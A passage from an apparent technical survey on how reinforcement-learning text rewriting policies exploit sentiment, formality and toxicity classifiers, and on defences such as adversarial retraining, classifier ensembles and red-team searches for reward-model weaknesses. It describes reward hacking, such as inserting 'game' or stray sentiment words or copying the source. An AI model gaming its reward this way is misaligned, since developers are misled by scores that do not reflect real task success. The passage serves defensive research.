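| Accuracy according to BERT | 70.4% | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| BLEU against human rewrites | 29.0 | 30.1 | – |

Accuracy fell by 21 points, but this does not show that the update failed, because the fastText classifier used for evaluation had learned from the same reviews as the reward classifier, and Liu and colleagues did not update it. It still treated "game" as strong evidence of a complaint, so a policy that stopped inserting the word was bound to lose accuracy. With the update, the policy's accuracy lead over human rewrites fell from 40 points to 19 when measured with fastText, and from 19 to 6 when measured with BERT.

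A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show an improvement, since a policy that stopped changing the sentiment would also score lower. Unchanged copies of the source sentences get 21.1% on this test. BLEU against the human rewrites can't rule out copying, because copies score 40.0, higher than either policy. Overlap with the source sentences is better evidence. It was 60.6 BLEU before the second stage began and 61.3 after the repair, so the policy hadn't started copying much more. Human raters also gave it slightly better style ratings than the two older systems in the comparison.

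The formula for f may explain why the repair was incomplete. "Game" occurs about 2.7 times per hundred negative reviews and 0.02 times per hundred positive ones. If we treat these counts as shares of sentences, the word's f as a sign of negative sentiment is 0.99 for a classifier trained without outputs. It drops to 0.04 if the classifier is also trained on outputs from a policy that uses "game" 291 times in 500 rewrites.

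A word that is equally common in all three groups has an f of one third, so "game" stops being an advantage when the policy uses it in about 5.4% of its outputs, or 27 of 500 rewrites. The repaired policy used it 26 times. The close match is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts 27 uses of "phone" in the 500 positive rewrites, where the policy used it 45 times. Still, the calculation shows that retraining can stop well short of the human rate. The classifier's human examples still mention games in negative reviews far more often than a good set of rewrites would.

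The formula also fits the zeros in the second row of the table. The word "game" has an f below 0.01 as a sign of positive sentiment, even if the policy never uses it. The policy's outputs serve only as examples to reject, so they can only lower a word's score. The repaired policy still removed the word from every review of a game that it had to make positive, and more adversarial retraining wouldn't have changed that. The developer would have to correct the human data, for example by adding positive reviews of games.

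### Evidence from other rewriting systems

RLS kept training its classifier because training it once beforehand was not enough. But the paper on RLS reports no results for a version without retraining, so it is unclear how much retraining contributed.

Human raters compared the complete system's rewrites with their source sentences. They judged the rewrite more likely to be in the target style for 90% of the negative reviews made positive, 91% of the positive reviews made negative and 83% of the informal sentences made formal. This was an easy test, since a rewrite only had to be closer to the target style than its source.

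Puzikov, Simoes and colleagues (2021) make the most direct comparison in *Empirical Evaluation of Supervision Signals for Style Transfer Models*. They added one of two training signals to a model that learns by rewriting a sentence and then restoring the original. The first was an adversarially trained classifier based on the extra-class version in *Style Transformer*. The second was minimum risk training, which they treat as a form of reinforcement learning. It generates several candidates and makes those with better style scores more probable.

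| Data | Adversarial training | Minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, short reviews | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Amazon | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| Yelp, several attributes at once | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 57.6% | 59.6% |

Puzikov and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no advantage over minimum risk training, and they found the results of adversarial training more variable. However, all these percentages come from fastText classifiers, which also appear to supply the style score in minimum risk training. A policy trained on a fixed classifier's score should do well when that classifier evaluates it, whether or not its rewrites are good. On the Amazon data, a lower score could even mean that the rewrites contain fewer false product names, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

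The adversarially trained models also stayed slightly closer to their sources on all four data sets, so part of the gap may come from making fewer changes. Puzikov and colleagues did not tune the settings of either method and report no human ratings or counts of suspicious words. Adding adversarial training to the starting model raised classifier accuracy on all four data sets (for example, from 34.4% to 47.3% on Amazon), but minimum risk training raised it more. The results provide little evidence about whether adversarial training prevents exploits, which is the main reason to use it here.

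### A moving reward, returning tricks and collapse

Updating the classifier during training changes the policy's goal, so the policy may not converge. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which concerns general reward models, identifies this as the main difficulty of adversarial training.

Updating the classifier also makes the reward curve hard to interpret. The same negative rewrite containing "game" could receive a reward of log 0.99 = −0.01 before an update and log 0.04 = −3.2 after it. A drop in reward may therefore come from a worse policy or a more accurate classifier.

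The policy can also return to exploits it has abandoned. Once it stops using "game", its new outputs no longer affect what the classifier learns about the word, but the human reviews still do. If the classifier trains only on human text and recent outputs, f rises from 0.04 back towards 0.99, and the policy can again use the word to increase its reward. Adding more human sentences doesn't help, since the false association came from them.

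Keeping old outputs in the mixture helps. If half of the outputs come from the period when the policy used "game" in 58% of its rewrites, and the other half don't contain the word, f stays below 0.09. But the classifier also keeps penalising good rewrites from earlier batches unless someone removes them from the mixture.

Another weakness of RLS is that its retraining leaves out human sentences in the source style. Early on, the classifier learns from the policy's failed outputs that a complaint isn't positive. Once the policy stops producing complaints, nothing in the objective prevents the classifier from forgetting this. Liu and colleagues' second term guards against this by continuing to train the classifier on human sentences with the wrong style.

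Training can also collapse if the classifier becomes much stronger than the policy. When it rejects every candidate with near certainty, a good rewrite may score hardly better than a bad one, so the policy learns little. GRPO would magnify the small differences that remain, including random ones. Developers can update the classifier less often, train it on reconstructions so that it can't reject text merely for being machine-written, or stop adversarial training once scores from a held-out classifier and human raters no longer improve.

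### Replacing the classifier between rounds

Replacing the classifier periodically gives the policy a fixed goal for at least one round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this approach for general reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeatedly retrained the reward model on updated feedback and then optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But with some ways of choosing its starting point for a new round, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

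A rewriting policy could run into the same problem. If it already inserts "game" in most sentences when the second round begins, training against the new classifier has to undo a strong tendency, and the policy may rarely produce the genuine rewrites that should replace those insertions. Restarting from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning avoids this, but loses any real progress the policy had made.

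A developer doesn't have to wait for the policy to stumble on each exploit. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to search for responses that a reward model overrates. This work also concerns open-ended generation. The searching policy receives

reward = score from the target model − λ × score from a second model

as long as the target model's score is above a threshold, and a lower reward otherwise. λ is typically above 1, so the search favours text that the target model likes and the second model strongly dislikes. The disagreement takes the place of a human verdict.

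The researchers used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They counted an attack as successful only if the target model scored the response above average and the larger model put it in about the bottom 5%. The search found such a response for every test prompt, while training a policy for three times the best number of steps produced them on only 1.3% of prompts. A policy's ordinary outputs may therefore be a slow way to find a classifier's mistakes, at least before the policy consistently exploits one of them.

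Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response labelled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They repeated this, keeping the earlier responses in the data, and after two rounds the search no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before reward hacking appeared.

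A failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe to optimise against. Tamber and colleagues found that a model can look more robust than it is if the attacker has too few attempts, so they allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each. They also found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, and that training against several kinds together worked better. This suggests that training a sentiment classifier on complaints with "great" added in front might not stop a policy from swapping nouns, so the training data should include examples of both.

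Another option may be to leave the reward model unchanged. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an "Auditor" to recognise exploits from a frozen reward model's internal activity, while another model searched for them. The Auditor then reduced the reward for suspicious responses during the main training. It also helped to suppress exploits in areas it had not been trained on. However, a policy could learn to fool a fixed auditor too, since it is also a classifier.

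### Strengthening a classifier with paraphrases

The labelling problem largely disappears if the generated text is supposed to keep its attribute. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained the language model FLAN-T5 to paraphrase sentences so that a classifier would get them wrong. Their method, TPRL, uses PPO with the reward

0.5 × (1 − p(true label | paraphrase)) + 0.5 × mutual implication

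Mutual implication is a separate model's estimate of how strongly each sentence implies the other. It suits this task better than ordinary similarity, which can be high for sentences with different meanings, such as "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a laptop". TPRL also uses a KL penalty.

After this training, the model paraphrases the classifier's training sentences. Kassem and Saad discarded paraphrases with a mutual implication below 0.5, gave the rest the label of their source and trained a new classifier on the old and new sentences together. They tested this on sentiment, news topics, hate speech and offensive language. These are the average results on adversarial test sentences:

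| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| BERT-large | 41.5% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 34.7% | 47.8% |

The average gain was nearly 8 points, but every classifier still got more than half of these sentences wrong. On the original test sets, the changes were small and mixed. DeBERTa's accuracy on film reviews rose from 94.9% to 95.8%, while RoBERTa-large's accuracy on offensive language fell from 85.9% to 84.5%.

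Some of the new labels were also wrong. In a small check on film reviews, human raters judged that 72% of TPRL's paraphrases kept the original sentiment. Training on the other 28% would teach a classifier errors, which a policy could later exploit if they share a pattern. Some of the remaining mistakes on the adversarial tests may be correct answers that were counted as wrong because the sentences were mislabelled. Training failed completely in one case, where the paraphraser never learned an effective way to fool BERT-base on hate speech.

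Training on paraphrases aimed at one classifier often improved others. BERT-large scored 91.4% on film reviews without paraphrases, 92.6% when trained on paraphrases aimed at itself, and 93.2% when trained on those aimed at DeBERTa. The classifiers evidently share some weaknesses, so a developer could reuse difficult paraphrases when replacing one classifier with another.

Kassem and Saad did not train a rewriting policy against the improved classifiers. A paraphraser that must keep the attribute would find some of the same tricks as a rewriting policy, such as wording that sounds positive in a negative review. It would be less likely to find noun swaps, because changing "oven" to "game" means the two sentences no longer imply each other. A developer could use paraphrases to strengthen the classifier before training the policy, then retrain the classifier on the policy's outputs to counter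 tricks the paraphraser missed.

### When someone else changes the classifier

When a third party owns the classifier, its updates aren't designed to counter a particular rewriting model's exploits, so an update can close an exploit or open a new one. Perspective API is the best-documented case, though the evidence comes from open-ended generation and from scoring existing text rather than from rewriting.

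*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) used Perspective to rescore a widely used set of prompts whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. Although the text had not changed, the number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. A rewriting policy trained and evaluated across such an update could appear to have become much less toxic without learning anything.

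Toxicity scores can go out of date within months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored one detoxification method's outputs shortly after publication, the average worst-case toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that would explain the change. In a public comparison of 37 language models, rescoring moved one from 35th to 23rd place on the share of toxic outputs.

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) tested a method that steers a language model away from toxic words as it writes. Because Perspective changes over time, they rescored the outputs of every method they compared instead of copying the published figures.

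Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a benchmark adds a new model. If the scores change, the classifier has changed and the older results need rescoring. Developers could take the same precaution during adversarial retraining by rescoring a fixed set of human rewrites, unchanged copies and known exploits after each update. This would show whether the classifier had started rejecting good rewrites or accepting exploits it previously rejected.

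According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another tool. Researchers will still be able to compare new rewrites with older ones if the older outputs are public, but they will have to score both with a different classifier.

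## Combining several classifiers

Adversarial retraining corrects a classifier after the policy has started to exploit it. Developers can also try to make exploits harder to find from the start by using a classifier ensemble, which combines the scores of several attribute classifiers into one reward. A stray word that raises one classifier's score may barely affect the others, so it raises the combined reward less than it would raise the reward from that classifier alone. The ensemble only helps if its classifiers make different mistakes.

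### Three ways to combine the scores

The usual rules for turning several scores into one reward are:

- mean: the average of the scores
- minimum: the lowest score
- mean minus spread: mean − c × standard deviation, where c sets how much disagreement costs

Suppose a policy must rewrite positive Amazon reviews as negative ones, and three classifiers trained on Amazon reviews score its outputs. One output is a genuine rewrite. Another puts a stray "awful" in front of the original praise, which leads two of the classifiers to classify it as negative. A third replaces a noun with "game", which all three classifiers associate with complaints. The scores are invented, and c is 0.5.

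| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rewrite | 0.80, 0.75, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stray "awful" | 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Noun changed to "game" | 0.98, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With the mean, the honest rewrite scores only 0.03 higher than the near-copy with the stray "awful", and the similarity reward can easily reverse that order. If the similarity scores are 0.85 for the honest rewrite and 0.95 for the near-copy, as in the earlier example, the totals are 1.63 and 1.69, so the near-copy gets the higher reward. With the minimum, the totals are 1.60 and 1.25, which keeps the honest rewrite ahead.

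Penalising the spread also stops the stray "awful" trick here, which loses by 1.62 to 1.54, but the result depends on how the rule measures spread. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract a multiple of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so subtracting half the variance lowers the trick's score by only 0.05, and the trick wins again by 1.64 to 1.63. Their reward models don't give probabilities, so this example doesn't show that they chose badly, but the multiplier c has to suit the scale of the scores.

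Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median. With three classifiers, the median is the middle score, however low the lowest is, so the text with the stray "awful" would get 0.95 and the honest rewrite 0.78.

None of these rules stops "game", because all three of its scores are higher than the honest rewrite's. Its scores are also closer together, so penalizing disagreement doesn't help.

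### Mistakes that classifiers share

Adding more classifiers of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose 40% of the tricks that fool one classifier exploit a bias in its training data, and therefore fool every other classifier trained on that data. Suppose also that each of the remaining tricks has an independent 10% chance of fooling any further classifier. Then 46% of the tricks still work with two classifiers and 40.6% with three, and adding more can't bring the share below 40%. Training then makes the surviving tricks more common because they still earn reward.

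The causes of wrong rewards that Pang and colleagues identified can help in choosing what kind of classifier to add. The last row of this table adds another cause to theirs, which matters most for formality.

| Cause of the shared mistake | Example | Classifier more likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that follow a pattern | Star ratings that mark a happy customer's complaints as positive | One trained on individually labelled sentences |
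| Correlations in the data | "Game" in negative Amazon reviews | One trained on restaurant or film reviews |
| Text unlike the training data | Repeated or cut-off sentences | One trained to recognise damaged text |
| A loose definition of the attribute | Capitals and full stops taken as formality | One trained under stricter labelling guidelines |

Retraining the same model with a different random seed addresses none of these causes and only guards against accidents of a single training run. A classifier with a different architecture processes sentences differently but still learns from the same labels and correlations, which is why BERT also rated the "game" and "phone" rewrites above human ones. Data from another source helps less against a misplaced "awful", so a classifier may need examples of misplaced sentiment words before it learns to discount them.

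Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured how much a classifier's design affects whether attacks on it also work on others. They trained 63 classifiers on the same data to detect sentiment in film reviews, and did the same for news topics. They then replaced words with synonyms to fool one classifier and tested the altered sentences on the others. As a baseline, they measured how often the altered sentences also fooled the same model trained with a different random seed.

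On film reviews, with one method of choosing synonyms, the rate fell 28.5 points below this baseline when the second classifier split text into different units, such as characters instead of words. It fell 14.5 points when the second classifier had a different architecture, and 4.5 points when it had a different number of layers. With another method of choosing synonyms, none of these changes lowered the rate by more than 5 points. Using classifiers with different designs can therefore offer some protection against tricks aimed at one of them, but how much depends heavily on how the tricks were found.

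Yuan and colleagues also found tricks without using any classifier. They counted how often each word occurred with each label in the training data, and used the counts to choose synonyms associated with the opposite label. Changing up to 30% of the words in a film review this way fooled the 63 classifiers 79.0% of the time on average, and BERT 45.1% of the time. Some of these changes may have altered the real sentiment, since synonyms rarely match exactly. But replacing "toilet" with "bathroom", a swap they found with the help of an ensemble, does not change the sentiment. In the training reviews, "toilet" happened to be associated with negative labels and "bathroom" with positive ones.

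### Evidence from rewriting

No published rewriting or detoxification system appears to have used an ensemble of attribute classifiers as its training reward, so there is no direct comparison with a single classifier. *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer* (2021) is typical in using one fixed convolutional classifier. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* also used one attribute classifier, as did Liu and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues. Gu and colleagues added a vocabulary score to their sentiment classifier, but the score and the classifier respond to the same sentiment words.

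Some systems combine several rewriters rather than several classifiers. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a system for Tatar in which three versions of a model produce 180 candidates for each toxic sentence. A single toxicity classifier and a similarity model then rank them. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that the classifier's mistakes will affect the result. If each candidate independently had a 1% chance of exploiting such a mistake, 84% of these batches would include at least one that did.

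*AMEND* has three critics, one each for toxicity, meaning and fluency, so it has only one toxicity score. The same 4-billion-parameter language model also produces all the critics' scores and the rewrites.

The closest comparison is work on rewriting documents to hide who wrote them. In *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) used a genetic search, which repeatedly replaces words and keeps the most successful versions. They guided the search with one of three authorship classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, or an ensemble of ten small SVMs, each using 30 randomly chosen features of the text. They then tested the rewritten documents on a range of other classifiers.

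| Classifier guiding the search | Average success against other classifiers | Similarity to the source (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 10.7% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 21.1% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble | 34.6% | 0.36 |

The averages exclude tests on the same kind of classifier that the edits were made to fool. For the single SVM, edits succeeded in 93.7% of those tests. Edits that fooled the SVM usually failed against other kinds of classifier, but edits that fooled the ensemble fooled others much more often.

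This result is useful for hiding an author's identity, but ambiguous for attribute rewriting. The ensemble may have forced the search to change the style more thoroughly, or it may have led the search to weaknesses that many classifiers share. The lower similarity score is consistent with more extensive changes, but doesn't show whether a human reader would find the style different.

Haroon and colleagues also found that ensembles did worse when their members disagreed more often. They think this is specific to their search because it relies on the ensemble's confidence, which disagreement lowers even when the ensemble is right. A reward based on average scores could have a similar problem if some members disagree because they are inaccurate.

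### Evidence from general reward models

The most detailed evidence on using ensembles as rewards concerns general reward models. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to choose the better response in each pair. They then trained five smaller reward models on these choices; the five differed only in their random seed. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the choices to imitate disagreement between human raters.

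In the first experiment, the small models were used to choose the best of 12,500 responses to each prompt. Ensembles raised the large model's score for the final result by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when some verdicts were reversed. With reversed verdicts, choosing by the mean still led to over-optimisation, where the large model's score falls as the selection gets stronger, but choosing by the minimum or with a variance penalty did not.

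Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model and reversed verdicts, prevention required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles of four performed about as well as ensembles of five.

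The experiment also showed that disagreement between the models can serve as a warning. With reversed verdicts, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward penalised variance. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that only some of the models scored too highly.

This design favoured ensembles. The large model both supplied the training verdicts and judged the results, so the verdicts had no systematic errors by its own standard. The researchers reversed verdicts at random, which left no pattern for all five models to learn, whereas labels based on star ratings or product categories do contain such patterns.

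Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pre-trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

These models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 outputs, their choices differed more than half the time.

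Ensembles of five improved the choice of summaries, and different pre-training helped more than different fine-tuning. A still larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original policy:

| Reward used to choose summaries | Share judged better than the original policy's |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pre-training | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pre-training | 90.0% |

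Both ensembles in the table used the mean. Differences between the rules for combining scores were generally small, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum was worse overall, although it did slightly better than the mean for the smaller models on summaries.

Reinforcement learning against ensembles whose members were pre-trained differently still produced obvious exploits that every member rewarded. About half of an assistant's replies became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and shared twice as much text with the original posts. News summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

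The copying matters especially in rewriting, where the similarity reward already encourages it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad outputs. Far from the training data, they can all make the same wrong extrapolation. They may therefore agree most about malformed text, where their scores are least meaningful.

### Later work on ensembles and multiple rewards

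Much later work reduces the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three scoring layers performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other options, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models or giving each member its own small set of trainable weights (LoRA) on top of a shared network. In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their final layer. But members that share a network lack the differences in pre-training that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Large language models used as members would also share mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues' ten judges did.

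Li and colleagues' 2026 experiments combine rewards for different goals, such as correct answers and short ones, instead of several scores for the same attribute. They also tested a deliberately flawed reward for giving a negative number as the answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. These are the shares of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of four attempts:

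| How the rewards were combined | With the reward for short answers | With the reward for negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Sum | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Sum after putting both on the same scale | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra reward only for correct answers | 58.1% | 63.2% |

Taking the minimum of the rewards did no better than adding them, even though the minimum gives nothing for a short wrong answer. The model still learned to guess, because a bare guess is occasionally right and then earns the full reward. When the second reward favoured negative answers, the minimum gave no reward on about 95% of the problems, even for correct answers.

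The parallel with classifier ensembles is loose, because a genuine rewrite should score well on every good classifier of the same attribute, whereas a carefully reasoned answer is often long. But using the minimum score across classifiers helps only if genuine rewrites can reliably score high on all of them. If one classifier gives most genuine rewrites low scores, a trick that scores high on every classifier may be the easiest way to earn reward.

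Li and colleagues also suggest a way to decide which reward to trust. They train the policy briefly on each reward alone and choose the reward that moves the policy least from its starting point. In their mathematics experiments, the reward for short or negative answers moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as the reward for correctness. A developer could compare attribute classifiers this way, though nobody appears to have tried it. The comparison could mislead in rewriting, because learning to add one stray word might move the policy less than learning to rewrite whole sentences.

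### What an ensemble costs

Every additional classifier has to score every candidate, but small classifiers need little compute to do this. Five classifiers the size of the smaller version of BERT have about 550 million parameters in total, less than a tenth as many as the 8-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues trained. Using large language models as judges would take far more compute. Pre-training several models, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, also takes a lot of compute, but a developer can download models that different organisations have pre-trained. Collecting new labels under different guidelines is probably a larger expense than the computing.

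Taking the minimum has another drawback, which is that a single classifier's mistake is enough to give a good rewrite a low score. Suppose each classifier independently gives a low score to 10% of good rewrites. With three classifiers, 27% of good rewrites get at least one low score, and with five, 41% do. If the classifiers all made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 10%. The independence that protects against tricks therefore also makes the minimum reject more good rewrites.

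A policy can avoid those rejections by writing only what every classifier accepts. It might overstate the sentiment, because a strong word is less likely to get a low score than a mild one. In detoxification, one classifier that penalises the word "gay" could be enough to teach the policy to delete it. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that using the minimum score can reduce performance because it is so conservative. Penalising the spread of the scores is a compromise, since one low score reduces the reward but doesn't determine it alone.

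Combining classifiers with different definitions can also change the task. If a developer used the lower of two scores, one from an ordinary GYAFC classifier and one from a stricter judge such as the GPT-4o one described earlier, the policy would have to meet the stricter definition of formality. That would discourage it from just correcting capitals, but it could make the rewrites stiffer than users want.

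A classifier used in the reward can no longer serve as a held-out check. This matters more with an ensemble, because tricks that still work against several classifiers are the most likely to fool others too. A held-out classifier trained on the same data may miss them. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they evaluated their policies with PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from the preference data, than with the larger reward model trained on that data. A developer with only one classifier from an independent source therefore has to choose between using it to improve the reward and keeping it to test the result.
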